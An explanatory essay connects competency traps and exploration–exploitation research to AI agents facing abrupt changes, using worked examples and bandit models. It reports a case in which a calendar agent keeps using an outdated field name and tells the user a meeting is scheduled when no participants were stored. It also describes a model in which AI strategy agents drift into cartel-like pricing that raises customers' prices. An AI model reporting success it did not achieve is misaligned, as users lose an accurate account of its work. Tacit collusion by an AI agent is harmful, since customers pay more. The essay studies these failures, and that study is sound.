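# Competency traps in firms and the failure of AI agents after abrupt change

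## What is a competency trap, and when would an AI agent be in one?

An organization is in a competency trap when it keeps using an inferior way of working because long practice has made it good at that way. The idea belongs to the study of organizational learning, a field between sociology and management research that asks how firms, armies and public agencies change their habits in response to their own past. In the classic definition, from Levitt and March's *Organizational Learning* (1988), good results with an inferior procedure lead an organization to build up experience with that procedure, so it never gets enough practice with a superior one to make the superior one worth using.

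Since about 2023, developers have built AI programs that record their past work and reuse what succeeded. Some of these programs keep using an old method after it has stopped working, which looks much like a competency trap. Whether it is one depends on distinctions that people don't usually make when they describe someone as stuck in their ways.

### Lock-in without any change

Levitt and March start from routines, which are the rules, procedures, strategies and technologies that an organization repeats without deciding afresh each time. In their example, an organization learns which software systems to use while its staff get better at the ones they use. The results it observes therefore depend on both how good a system could be and how practised the staff are at it.

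Suppose an office could process 100 invoices a day on system A and 130 on system B, given full practice on either. After three years on A, the staff process 95 a day. In a trial week on B, they process 60. The manager goes back to A, correctly judging that it is the better system for the office this month. Another year on A raises the figure to 97, but the staff never get the months of practice on B that they would need to surpass it.

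Nothing outside the office has changed. The invoices are the same, and A works as well as before. The office forgoes thirty-odd extra invoices a day, but nobody there sees the loss. Levitt and March count the standard typewriter keyboard and the gasoline car engine as familiar cases, and neither of those stopped working. They think a trap is more likely when newer procedures are better than older ones, because people will always have had more practice with the older ones. But the arrival of a better method is a different event from the breakdown of the old one.

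Levitt and March doubt that a status quo survives when an alternative has much greater potential. If B could handle 400 invoices a day, for example, even a clumsy trial week would probably reveal its advantage. Formal models of lock-in suggest that the speed of learning also matters. The risk falls when an organization learns quickly within a new routine, but rises when it learns quickly which routine to choose, presumably because it commits itself before it has become good at anything else.

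### Collapse after a change is a separate claim

In the better-known story, a successful firm meets a new technology or a new market and goes out of business. Levinthal and March (1993) tell both stories, in different places, in *The Myopia of Learning*. In their competency trap, which they also call the success trap, exploitation drives out exploration. Exploitation means using and refining the option that now looks best, while exploration means trying others to learn how good they are. A restaurant exploits when it cooks its best-selling dish again and explores when it puts an untried dish on the menu for a week. Exploitation brings results sooner and more certainly, so an organization that learns from results does more of it, gets better at it, and therefore gives up more each time it experiments.

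In a separate passage, Levinthal and March argue that specialized learners drift away from other sources of experience and become more vulnerable when their environment changes. Their example is Ford, which reduced the cost of making the Model T and then had to close its factory for a considerable time to switch to the Model A.

March (1991) had already simulated the two situations separately in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*. When reality is fixed, the members of an organization and its shared code of beliefs settle on the same views, some of them wrong, and stay there. An organization that has settled has no disagreement left to learn from, so if reality keeps shifting, its accuracy declines to chance unless new people join.

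A regime change abruptly and lastingly alters which actions lead to which outcomes, while the goal stays the same. The invoice office would face one if its biggest customers stopped accepting the files that system A produces. Being trapped might not hurt the office then, because in Levitt and March's account of trial and error, a routine becomes less likely to be used whenever it fails. A run of rejected invoices should therefore push the office towards B, which was the better system all along, so the change might free it from the trap. For the office to fail instead, something must prevent that switch. For example, the rejections might never reach anyone who could act on them, or the staff might not get good at B before the money runs out. Levinthal and March raise the problem of too little time for powerful firms that have long shaped their own markets and have let their skill at adapting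 decline. Evidence of lock-in is therefore weak evidence that a firm will collapse after a change, and a firm can collapse without ever having favoured an inferior routine.

### AI agents and the changes they meet

An AI agent is a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them with some autonomy, using tools where necessary to reach a goal. For example, an agent might read a request for a meeting, call a calendar service and book the slot. This definition follows the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, which reserves "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that work on longer and more open-ended tasks. The OECD also describes agents as adapting to changing inputs and contexts, but whether they do so is better treated as an open question than as part of the definition.

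Many current agents are built around a large language model, a neural network that has learned from huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Software called the harness gives the model its instructions and carries out the actions the model writes.

*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a small regime change staged for such agents. A calendar service listed a meeting's participants in a field named "attendees", and an agent filled it in correctly. The service then renamed the field "guests". The agent's next request came with a tool definition that listed the new name, but the agent still wrote "attendees". The service accepted the call, ignored the unrecognised field and stored a meeting with no participants, and the agent told the user that the meeting was scheduled. An agent without the earlier task wrote "guests" and succeeded. The change was silent,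 meaning that it produced no error message and the outdated action appeared to work.

This case is not a competency trap by Levitt and March's definition. "Attendees" had been the right word rather than an inferior one, and writing "guests" takes no practice. The case resembles the other story, in which success becomes a liability when conditions change.

Machine-learning researchers use a broader term, distribution shift, for any difference between the data or conditions a system learned from and those it now meets. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. This is a covariate shift, because the inputs change but the correct label for a pedestrian does not. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes this from concept shift,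 in which the relation between input and correct answer changes. Formally, p(y|x), the probability of answer y given input x, changes. A regime change is closest to concept shift, since the same request now calls for a different action. The match is imperfect because, in the calendar case, the tool definition changed too, and that is part of the input. Agents also differ from classifiers in that a classifier's answers need not affect what data it sees next, whereas an agent usually sees only the results of the actions it takes.

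Continual learning is the ability to improve over time from experience while keeping what is still useful in earlier knowledge. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional assignments that build on one another, gives the example of an agent that corrects its procedure after a failed tool call and uses the corrected version afterwards. Researchers have traditionally focused on forgetting, in which training on a new task overwrites what was learned from an old one. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) adds the reverse error, in which a learner fails to revise a belief that has become false, and calls it "catastrophic memorizing". The paper also separates slow drift, such as the movement in company filings from year to year, from discrete changes of fact. A learner should keep whatever persists under slow drift, but after a discrete change it must revise the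 affected belief and leave the rest alone. Regime changes are discrete, so an agent that discarded everything it knew about calendars because one field had been renamed would also have handled the change badly.

### Where an agent keeps its history

A firm stores its experience in its files, rule books, buildings and shared habits. Levitt and March observe that routines pass on "the lessons, but not the history" to people who were not there. For example, a new clerk learns to send invoices in a certain format but never hears why anyone chose it. An AI agent stores its experience in fewer places, and they differ more sharply from one another.

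Some history is stored in the weights, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. When a network trains on a million successful episodes, their effects are spread across the weights, so it is hard to trace a given habit to the episode behind it. The review *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) treats the difficulty of selectively updating such knowledge as a central limitation.

Running estimates of what works are much simpler. An advertising system might record the share of viewers who clicked on each version of an advert, and show the version with the highest share. *Memento-Skills* (2026) describes a language-model agent that keeps similar estimates. The agent saves reusable procedures, or skills, as folders of instructions and code, and records the share of attempts in which each skill succeeded, starting at 0.5.

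An agent also keeps some material in readable form, including the conversation so far, notes in a file, records of old tasks and saved skills. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) divides this material into working memory, which is the text the model can take in at one time (its context window), and external memory, which the agent fetches from a separate store. A person can read and delete entries of either kind.

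*Continual Learning Exam* has a compact notation for all this. Let θ stand for the weights, s for everything the agent retains outside them, and e for new experience. A learning step U turns the old pair into a new one:

(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

When the weights stay fixed, the step reduces to U(θ, s, e) = (θ, s′), so whatever the agent learns on the job has to go into s. Most language-model agents in use work this way. *Memento-Skills* attributes this to the cost and complexity of continual retraining, and *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) adds that memories in weights are hard to audit and delete. Even agents called "self-evolving" often have fixed weights. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) examines systems that refine their own harness from task outcomes while the weights remain frozen. One exception is *Route to Remember* (2026), whose experiments trained a user's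 history into a model's weights. The memory did well on recent material but lost facts as they aged, and it could not recognise that a fact was missing from the record.

The phrase "optimized on a long history" covers quite different systems. A network that learned one game over millions of rounds stores its history in its weights, while the advertising system stores its history as a column of averages. A language-model agent usually has two histories. Its developer put a very long one into the weights before release, and that one no longer changes. The other is short, perhaps an afternoon's worth, and is stored in the agent's conversation and notes. Deleting the conversation and notes immediately makes the agent a novice again, but nobody can erase a firm's experience this way.

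To be in a competency trap in the strict sense, an agent with fixed weights would have to get better at a procedure by using it and choose procedures by their results, while a better procedure was within reach. Saved skills make all of this possible. *Memento-Skills* describes an agent that rewrites a skill when it fails and looks for a different approach when the skill's success rate falls below a threshold, but does neither after a success. If a skill works four times in five and that clears the threshold, the agent can keep patching it without discovering an approach that would work every time. A trap is therefore possible, but this doesn't show that the agent is in one. Its accuracy on two benchmarks was 13.7 and 20.8 percentage points higher than that of a version with a static memory, though accuracy scores don't measure whether there was a better skill that the agent never wrote. Language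 models also learn a new interface quickly from its documentation, and by Levitt and March's reasoning, fast learning within a new routine makes lock-in less likely.

### Three ways of failing after a change

When a learner with a long record of success does badly after a regime change, the cause may be any of three faults, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

Preferring the old method is the fault most like the original competency trap. The learner knows of an alternative and could carry it out, but picks the old method because of its record. The invoice office has this fault if the manager understands system B and still prefers the old system because of the 95. The natural test is to require the staff to use B for six months and see whether they overtake the 95.

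The calendar agent looks more like a case of failing to notice. The tool definition it had just received included the new field name, but the agent did not use it, and the service's reply did not indicate a problem. Firms can also fail to notice a change. Levitt and March point out that in very good times, or when targets are low, only an exceptionally unsuitable routine leads to failure, so good results reveal little about whether the routine still fits. One test for this fault is to tell the learner plainly what has changed. If it switches, the problem was noticing, but if it does not, it may prefer the old method. Each problem can also make the other worse, because a learner that only exploits its current method sees only that method's results, and its record will not show an improvement anywhere else.

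Inability to learn the new method shows only when a learner that has given up the old one practises the new one and improves more slowly than a beginner would, or not at all. Ford's changeover is closer to this than to the other faults, because the company had decided on the new car and had difficulty making it. The corresponding concern in neural networks is loss of plasticity, a trained network's declining ability to learn new things, which is distinct from forgetting old ones. Testing for this inability requires comparing the learner with a fresh one that gets the same practice on the new task. A language model with frozen weights cannot lose plasticity during deployment, because its weights don't change. Any rigidity it shows then comes from its training or from the text in its context.

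## How does learning from success lock a learner in?

The invoice office fell into a competency trap even though nothing around it changed. Success with a procedure led the office to use it more, which made the office more skilled at it and led to more success.

The step from use to skill has firm evidence behind it. Levitt and March cite research on aircraft production in the 1930s and the Second World War, in which the labour needed for each airframe fell as the number already built rose, roughly by the rule

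Cₙ = C₁ × n^(−a)

Here Cₙ is the direct labour cost of the nth airframe and a is a constant. If a is 0.32, for example, the cost falls by a fifth each time the total number built doubles. Researchers have since fitted the same curve to many other products, though the speed of learning varies widely between industries.

### A worked example

Suppose a repair shop can fix a certain fault by procedure A or procedure B. With full practice, A would work 60% of the time and B 80%, so their potentials are 0.6 and 0.8. A beginner achieves half of a procedure's potential, and practice closes the gap:

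success rate after n uses = potential × (1 − 0.5e^(−n/20))

The shop learned A before B came along. After 40 uses, A works at a rate of about 0.56, while untried B would work at 0.40. A mechanic who tries B once or twice and goes back to A has judged the two correctly, as the manager of the invoice office did.

The order in which the procedures arrive determines which one the shop prefers. If both had been new on the same day, B would have led from the first repair, by 0.40 to 0.30. But nine uses of A raise its rate above 0.40, and from then on a shop that compares current rates prefers A.

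If the shop switched anyway, B would pass A's present rate after about 11 uses, and the shop would lose about 0.8 of a successful repair in total over those uses. But A would also have improved a little over the same period. With that improvement included, as it is in the table, B needs 12 uses to catch up and the loss is about 0.9 of a repair.

| Further uses | Success rate on A, if the shop stays | Success rate on B, if it switches | Successful repairs gained or lost so far by switching |
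|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.49 | −0.6 |
| 12 | 0.58 | 0.58 | −0.9 |
| 28 | 0.59 | 0.70 | about 0 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.80 | +12.7 |

The switch makes up for its early losses after 28 repairs, and over 100 repairs it brings in almost 13 extra successes. A shop that always picks the procedure with the better current rate never gets them. Even a shop that runs a proper trial may miss them if it judges B by its average over the whole trial, because that average includes the early failures and takes 24 uses to reach 0.56.

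### Two speeds of learning

In Levitt and March's account, a firm is more likely to fall into a trap if it chooses between routines quickly, but less likely if it masters new ones quickly. The repair shop shows why. If the shop gives up on a procedure after five disappointing uses, it will drop B at a rate of 0.49, while B is still improving by more than a percentage point with every use. If the mechanics learned B four times as fast, they would pass A's present rate after three uses, losing about a quarter of one repair along the way.

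Levinthal and March add that the two kinds of learning can substitute for each other. Refining an existing technology removes some of the pressure to look for a better one, so a mechanic who finds a shortcut in procedure A has less reason to try B. They call the result myopia, and its most obvious form is neglect of the long run. In the repair shop, switching to B brings losses in the first dozen uses and gains later.

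Another form is neglect of what happens elsewhere. When one firm's experiment succeeds, other firms can copy it, but the firm that tries a failed experiment bears the cost alone. Each firm therefore does best by waiting for the others, and if they all wait, there is nothing to copy. Levinthal and March also describe a neglect of failure. People who settle into work they are good at fail less often, and they come to overrate their chances in work they have never done. This overconfidence can partly offset the trap, because it leads managers to try risky things that better-informed managers would avoid.

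Raising the target is one way out. Organizations tend to search for alternatives when results fall below their target, so a shop that is content with 56% has little reason to search. If the owner hears that a rival fixes 75% of such faults and adopts that as the target, 56% becomes a failure. Levinthal and March name false feedback about the value of exploring as another way out. Here, that would mean telling the mechanics that B is working better than it is.

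More experimenting does not solve the problem by itself, however. Levinthal and March describe a failure trap, in which an organization tries a new idea, does badly because it has no experience with it, and moves on to the next. A shop that used B five times, then C, then D, would drop each one before getting good at it. It needs to stick with one alternative long enough to improve, which is hard when the early results are poor.

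### Agreeing too soon

In March's 1991 simulation of mutual learning, the organization gets stuck even though nobody practises anything. The simulation represents reality as 30 dimensions, each set at random to 1 or −1. Each of the 50 members has a belief of 1, −1 or 0 about each dimension, where 0 means no opinion. The organization also has a code of official beliefs, all of which start at 0.

In each period, a member who disagrees with the code on some dimension adopts the code's position with probability p₁, provided that the code has one. The code, in turn, learns from the members whose beliefs match reality on more dimensions than its own do. If most of this better-informed group disagrees with the code on a dimension, the code stays the same with probability (1 − p₂)^k, where k is the number in the group who differ from the code minus the number who don't. For example, if the code's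 position is −1, and five of seven better-informed members hold 1 while two hold −1, then k is 3. With p₂ at 0.5, the code stays at −1 with probability 0.125.

Nobody in March's simulation observes reality. True beliefs spread only because the people who happen to hold more of them have more influence on the code, the organization's shared set of beliefs. March ran each setting 80 times and found that when members adopted the code quickly, the organization reached agreement sooner but ended up with less accurate beliefs. Accuracy was highest by far when the code learned fast and members learned slowly. Each member gains by adopting the code because it is usually closer to the truth than the average member is. But the code can learn only from people who disagree with it, and members who adopt it quickly stop disagreeing before it has learned what they knew.

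For the same average learning speed, an organization with very fast and very slow learners ended with more accurate beliefs than one whose members all learned at the same rate. The slow learners contributed a disproportionate share of the improvement, but the fast learners got more than their share of the benefit until everyone agreed. March points out that individuals therefore have no obvious reason to learn slowly, although the organization needs some of them to.

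Staff turnover has a similar effect. March gave each member some chance of leaving in each period and replaced those who left with recruits whose beliefs were random. Recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced, but when members adopted the code quickly, moderate turnover made the code more accurate after 20 periods, because a few recruits were right about something everyone else had wrong. Turnover only did harm when members adopted the code slowly, since there was already plenty of disagreement. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which adds other features of real organizations to the simulation, also finds that a low level of turnover makes up for members adopting the code quickly. Experimentation by members helps a great deal in that version, though too much is harmful.

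These slow learners are consistent with the repair shop, where learning B quickly was an advantage. March's members are slow to give up their opinions, while the mechanics were quick to acquire a skill. The simulation is also harsher than most workplaces in one respect, because its members cannot test their beliefs, whereas a real firm with a false belief about its customers would get some complaints.

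### When a bad start is only bad luck

The mechanics who tried B got poor results because they had no practice. Poor first results can also come from chance, in which case the learner underestimates the option from the start. Theorists study this situation with the multi-armed bandit, a model in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and sees only the outcome of the option it chose.

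A learner that repeats whatever succeeded corrects its overestimates more readily than its underestimates. It keeps choosing an option it overrates and soon discovers the mistake, but it avoids an option it underrates and so gets no further evidence about it. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call the result the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will afterwards avoid cold ones too. They show that this way of learning biases the learner against risky and new options. The bias can make a learner look averse to risk or change even when it is not.

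A learner can come to underestimate an option without avoiding it completely. Denrell (2024) gives a small example in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*. An option pays 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries it twice. If the average of those two payoffs is positive, it tries the option ten more times, and otherwise only once more. It then averages all the payoffs. The expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up with a negative average.

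To see why, compare two learners. One begins with an average of 1, so its first two payoffs add up to 2. Ten more payoffs follow, worth 0 on average, and the expected final figure is 2/12, or about 0.17. The other begins with an average of −1. It adds only one more payoff, and its expected final figure is −2/3. Good luck and bad luck were equally likely, but the lucky learner's early results were diluted and the unlucky learner's were not. For a first sample of k payoffs, followed by h more after a good start or l more after a bad one, the expected error is

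−σ√k(h − l) / (√(2π)(k + l)(k + h))

where σ is the standard deviation of the payoffs. The error grows in proportion to σ, so an option with erratic payoffs suffers more than a steady one with the same average. It disappears if h equals l, meaning that the learner fixes the amount of sampling in advance. It also fades as the samples get larger, so the problem belongs mostly to learners who decide on little evidence.

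More sophisticated learning reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Denrell considers Bayesian learners, who start with a correct view of how good options tend to be and give each observation its proper weight. Their beliefs are right on average. But in a version of the example where half of all options are below zero, between 53% and 58% of these learners believe their own option is below zero, depending on how noisy the payoffs are. The average is still right because the pessimists hold mild beliefs based on few observations, while a smaller number of optimists hold stronger ones.

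Denrell and March find that the bias shrinks when learners adapt slowly, imprecisely or with an unreliable memory. A shop might try B again next year because nobody remembers how badly it went. But the same shop is also more likely to persist with a procedure that is poor now and will stay poor however much the shop practices it.

### Is the trap a mistake?

The repair shop looked only at current results, but foresight does not remove the bias. *Revisiting the competency trap* (Denrell and Le Mens, 2020) shows this for a rational learner who follows the best possible strategy for balancing exploration and exploitation. This learner still comes to prefer options that start well and get worse with practice over options that start badly and improve, even when the two have the same expected value.

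The cause is again that some mistakes are corrected less often than others. Two trainees might do equally good work over a full year, even though one starts strongly and fades while the other starts weakly and improves. If their employer underrates the second trainee after a poor first month and ends the contract, the employer never sees the better months and so never corrects the opinion. Denrell and Le Mens conclude that many selection systems, including optimally designed ones, will be biased against late bloomers.

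So an organization can be stuck with an inferior procedure without anybody there having reasoned badly. Whether keeping the procedure was a mistake depends on what the organization could have known about the alternative and how long it would have had to benefit. Suppose the repair shop isn't sure that B will improve. With practice, B's success rate may climb towards 0.8, or it may stay at 0.40. If it stays there and the shop returns to A after a trial of 12 uses, the shop loses about 2.4 successful repairs. If the shop has 100 repairs ahead of it and the trial settles the question, the trial is worth running as long as the chance that B improves is above about 16%. With only 40 repairs ahead, the chance has to be above 59%.

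A shop that reasonably puts the chance at 10% is right not to try B in either case. If B would have improved, the shop is in a competency trap even though it has made no error, and it will never find out. Real trials are also less informative than this calculation assumes. Over 12 uses, a B that improves would succeed 5.9 times on average and one that doesn't would succeed 4.8 times, and luck can easily hide a difference of about one repair.

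Some trapped organizations are still clearly making a mistake. A shop that looks only at current rates would turn B down even if it were 90% sure of the improvement and had a thousand repairs to do. Denrell and Le Mens also compare options of equal expected value, so preferring the fast starter need not do much harm in their case. Here B has the higher potential, so a learner with a long future does worse by ignoring it. Their result does show, however, that planning ahead does not by itself free a learner from the bias.

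### When AI agents choose the strategy

*When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, a theoretical paper in the journal *Strategy Science*, applies this kind of reasoning to firms that hand over their strategy to AI agents. Each firm in a market has its own agent, which chooses from a set of possible business models that may number in the trillions. The agent also has a set of theories about what follows from each choice, and it assigns each theory a probability. In each period, it picks the business model with the best forecast over a fixed number of future periods. It then sees the result of that choice, but not what other choices would have brought, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule.

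The main theorem is that such a market eventually settles, with probability 1, into an approximate self-confirming equilibrium, in which every agent's choice is the best one according to its own forecasts, and its forecasts about what it will actually experience are almost exactly right. For any margin ε > 0, there comes a time after which the forecast probability of any event on the path the agent is following is within ε of the true probability. Forecasts about business models that the agent doesn't use can stay wrong forever, because the agent never tests them.

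The paper illustrates this with two firms that make the same product at a cost of 10 per unit. The price is 100 minus their combined output. Each firm can choose an output of 22.5, 30 or 45, and it observes the price with some noise. At the start, both happen to believe that low output goes with high prices, and they forecast profits of 837, 778 and 534 for the three choices. Both choose 22.5. The price is usually 55, which is higher than they expected, so they grow more confident in that choice. Leaving the noise aside, each earns about 1,013. A firm that moved to 30 while its rival stayed at 22.5 would earn 1,125, but neither ever tries it, so both keep forecasting a profit of 778 for that output.

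Either agent's forecasts would look excellent in an audit, because they can only be checked against things that happened. The agents need not look stagnant either. A business model may itself call for constant research and new products, so a firm can keep launching products after its agent has stopped trying new business models. According to the paper, first-time choices become rare long before the agents have tried every business model in the catalogue.

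This differs from the repair shop in two ways. The business models don't improve with practice, so wrong beliefs alone are enough to keep the agents from switching. Also, the untried option is better only if one firm switches alone. If both firms raised output to 30, each would earn 900, less than before. The two agents earn the profits of a cartel without communicating or intending to, and their customers pay higher prices as a result.

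The theorem describes modelled agents and is not an observation of real ones. The paper notes that its authors know of no AI system in use that runs a firm's strategy from end to end. The proof also depends on several assumptions:

- The sets of firms, business models and possible outcomes are finite.
- The probabilities linking choices to outcomes never change.
- Each agent sees its own choices and their results.
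- Each agent's library already contains a theory that correctly predicts what the agent will experience, and the agent gives that theory some probability from the start.

The last assumption favors the agents, as the paper acknowledges, and without something like it we couldn't expect the forecasts to become accurate. The second limits the theorem to stable environments. The theorem also sets no time limit, so a market could take a month or a century to settle. It allows agents to get stuck with inferior choices but doesn't imply that they always will. Little in the mathematics is specific to AI, and the paper compares its result with earlier work on managers who invested too little in improving their processes because they learned only from the results of their own choices.

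In the model, a human manager can break the equilibrium by adding a new business model to the agent's catalogue, which starts a new round of learning. The paper assumes that people, unlike current AI systems, can sense when something is missing from the catalogue. It calls this its most controversial assumption and leaves open how long it will hold, but the convergence theorem doesn't depend on it.

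Managers may prefer to leave things alone. In the paper's calculation, searching for a cheaper way to operate is worthwhile only if

ηδ^d(2ω − 1)s / (1 − δ) > K + φ + η(1 − δ^d)V

On the left, η is the chance that the search succeeds, s is the saving per period, δ is the value today of one unit of profit next period, and d is the number of periods until the market settles again. ω is the probability the manager assigns to the market returning to its comfortable state, in which case the firm keeps the saving. Otherwise competition breaks out and the firm loses as much as it would have gained. On the right, K is the cost of the search, φ is the expected damage from disruption and rivals' reactions, and V is the value of carrying on as before.

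Suppose δ = 0.95, d = 4, η = 0.5, ω = 0.8, s = 100, and K and φ add up to 200. The left side is then about 489. For a firm whose present business is worth 2,000, the right side is about 386, so the firm should search. For a firm worth 20,000, the right side is about 2,055, so it should not search, even though the saving is the same. An owner therefore has less reason to disturb an agent that has done better. Much of this result comes from the assumption, in the last term, that the firm earns nothing from its existing business while the market settles down again. If a firm could test the new model in one region and keep its normal income elsewhere, a much smaller saving would justify searching.

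## Does a longer history slow recovery after a change?

In the repair shop and in the market run by AI agents, the options stayed the same. A regime change alters the returns from an option, so the learner's experience of it becomes out of date. How long the learner keeps trusting that experience depends on how it forms beliefs from past outcomes.

Management scholars and machine-learning researchers both study this with the multi-armed bandit, and often with the same rule for updating beliefs:

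q ← q + δ(outcome − q)

Here q is the learner's belief about an option's average payoff, and the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The step size δ is the weight the learner gives its newest observation. If q is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, a success raises q to 0.55.

### Two ways to weigh the past

One common choice is δ = 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of earlier trials of that option. The belief is then the average of all outcomes so far, so each new outcome gets less weight than the previous one did when it arrived. The alternative is to keep δ constant, so that older outcomes count for less than recent ones. With δ at 0.05, outcomes from more than 60 trials ago together have less than 5% of the total weight.

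Suppose an option has paid 0.9 on average over n trials and then drops to 0.3 for good. The learner believes that an alternative pays 0.5, and it always picks the option it rates higher. After m trials at the new level, the averaging learner's expected belief is

(0.9n + 0.3m) / (n + m)

This falls below 0.5 only when m is greater than 2n. A learner with a history of 100 trials therefore needs more than 200 bad trials before it switches, and one with a history of 1,000 needs more than 2,000. If the alternative's true success rate is 0.5, the first learner loses about 40 successes by switching late, and the second loses about 400.

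With a constant step size, the expected belief after m trials is 0.3 + 0.6(1 − δ)^m, which does not depend on n. At δ = 0.05, the learner switches after 22 trials, whatever its history, and loses between four and five successes.

The drawback of a constant step size is a noisier belief while nothing is changing. The table shows this for learners whose belief stood at 0.9 when the option dropped. The last column gives the standard deviation of the belief before the drop, which measures how far it typically is from the truth.

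| How the learner weighs its history | Trials needed to switch | Typical error before the change |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 100 outcomes | just over 200 | 0.03 |
| Average of 1,000 outcomes | just over 2,000 | 0.01 |
| Constant δ = 0.01 | 110 | 0.02 |
| Constant δ = 0.05 | 22 | 0.05 |
| Constant δ = 0.2 | 5 | 0.10 |

An error of 0.05 hardly matters when the options have average rewards of 0.9 and 0.5. But if the averages were 0.60 and 0.55, a learner with δ = 0.05 that kept using the better option would estimate its reward at below 0.55 about a quarter of the time. A learner averaging 1,000 outcomes would almost never make that mistake. Averaging the whole history makes sense for a learner that is sure its environment is stable.

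### Improvements in an option nobody uses

The learner in this example gets evidence of the change because its favourite option starts failing. Suppose instead that the favourite still yields 0.9 while the alternative improves from 0.5 to 0.95. A purely greedy learner, which always picks the option it rates highest, never detects the improvement. A constant step size does not help, because the rule updates only the estimate for the option just tried.

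Occasional experiments help, but slowly. If the learner tries the alternative once in every 20 trials and δ is 0.05, the expected belief rises above 0.9 after 43 tries, or about 860 trials.

Garivier and Moulines (2008) prove in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* that the less a learner explores, the longer it may keep an inferior option after a change. They apply the result to the standard upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, which adds a bonus to each option's average payoff and picks the option with the highest total. The bonus is larger for options the learner has tried less. In a stable environment of T rounds, UCB tries an inferior option only about log T times, which makes it efficient. But if one of those neglected options becomes the best, the expected loss can be of the order of T/log T. For a million rounds, that is about 72,000, multiplied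 by a constant that depends on the payoffs.

In their simulation, UCB reacted much faster to one change than to another. One option succeeds half the time throughout 10,000 rounds. Another succeeds 40% of the time, except between rounds 3,000 and 5,000, when it succeeds 90% of the time. UCB moved to the improved option very quickly because its estimate of that option was still uncertain. After round 5,000, it took a very long time to switch back because the option's long record of success kept its average high.

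Garivier and Moulines also tested a sliding window, which averages only the most recent rounds. In the worked example, a learner that averages its last 50 trials would switch after 34 bad ones, however long it had been successful before. Combining the window with UCB also makes the learner retry neglected options, because an option's bonus grows as its old trials drop out of the window. In the simulation, this version and one that gradually discounts old outcomes both recovered much faster than standard UCB.

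### When change favours exploitation

Posen and Levinthal (2012), in *Chasing a Moving Target*, show that a firm in a changing industry often should not experiment more, because whatever it learns from its experiments will go out of date too.

In their simulation, each organization chooses among ten options for 500 periods, gaining one unit for a success and losing one for a failure. The success rates come from a bell-shaped distribution around 0.5. Beliefs start at 0.5, and each one is then the average of all outcomes with that option. The organization picks option i with probability

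e^(10qᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(10qⱼ/τ)

where τ sets how much it explores. If it holds beliefs of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.7 about three options, it picks the middle one almost always when τ is 0.02, 79% of the time when τ is 0.5, and 58% of the time when τ is 1. Posen and Levinthal ran 25,000 organizations, divided equally among five values of τ.

In a stable environment, the best value of τ was about 0.56. Organizations with τ at 1 ended up with more accurate beliefs but earned less, because they switched options roughly every other period and made little use of what they knew.

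Posen and Levinthal then added shocks, which occurred in each period with a fixed probability. When a shock occurred, each option had a 50% chance of getting a new success rate, drawn from the same distribution. The best amount of exploration rose as the probability of a shock increased from zero to about 1%, but fell over most of the range they tested, which went up to 32%.

The explanation is how long knowledge lasts. With shocks in 1% of periods, an option keeps its success rate for 200 periods on average, which is long enough to make some experimenting worthwhile. With shocks in 8% of periods, the average falls to 25, and an organization with ten options can hardly try each of them twice in that time. To separate the decay of old knowledge from the gain from new learning, Posen and Levinthal froze some organizations' beliefs at period 400 and let others go on learning until period 500.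 As the shock rate rose to about 2%, old knowledge decayed faster and organizations gained more from new learning. Above that rate, the gain from new learning levelled off and then declined.

Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2022) make the same point in *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* with two coins that each pay a dollar for heads. One is known to land heads 99% of the time. The other always lands heads or always lands tails, but at every step there is a 99% chance that it is replaced with a new coin, equally likely to be either type. One toss reveals its type, but that information is almost always useless by the next toss. The best plan is to ignore this coin and earn 99 cents a toss on average. Thompson sampling, a popular method that picks each option with the probability that it is currently the best, keeps tossing the second coin and earns at most 75 cents on average.

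Change also affects how much an organization explores when its policy stays the same. In Posen and Levinthal's simulation, frequent shocks made the options look more alike. At a shock rate of 8%, the variance among an organization's beliefs was nearly a third lower than in a stable environment, so an organization with the same τ switched more often. But when shocks improved the options on average, organizations explored less, because they took their better results as evidence for the option they were already using, although the others had improved too. A firm in a growing market could make this mistake and not notice, because its results might not decline.

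As an illustration, Posen and Levinthal compare two carmakers after oil prices rose in 2007. General Motors moved money into an electric car, the Volt, which reached the market in 2010, when oil was cheaper and buyers had less to spend. Ford put more of its effort into refining existing engines. But they concede that later rises in fuel prices might justify GM's investment, and a comparison of two companies can't show which policy is better in general.

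### Discarding stale evidence

The organizations in this simulation average their whole history, so they are like the slow learners in the worked example. In *Pack Light on the Move*, LiCalzi and Marchiori (2014) object that such a learner is a poor guide to behaviour under change, and that 500 periods are too few to show its long-run performance. They repeated the simulation for up to 5,000 periods, averaging 5,000 runs for each result, and compared the original learner with two that discard old evidence.

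One of their rules deals with options that may have gotten worse. Whenever the organization uses an option with at least 30 recorded trials, it splits the record into an older and a newer half. It then deletes the older half with a probability equal to the difference between the two halves' success rates. If the option succeeded 90% of the time in the older half and 30% in the newer one, that probability is 60%.

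Chance differences between the halves of the record also lead to deletions. If an option steadily succeeds 90% of the time and the record holds 30 outcomes, the probability of a deletion is about 9% per trial. So even after using the option a thousand times, an organization will usually be averaging fewer than a hundred outcomes.

The fuller rule also covers options that may have improved. At each deletion, the organization resets to 0.5 its belief about every option it hasn't tried since the previous deletion.

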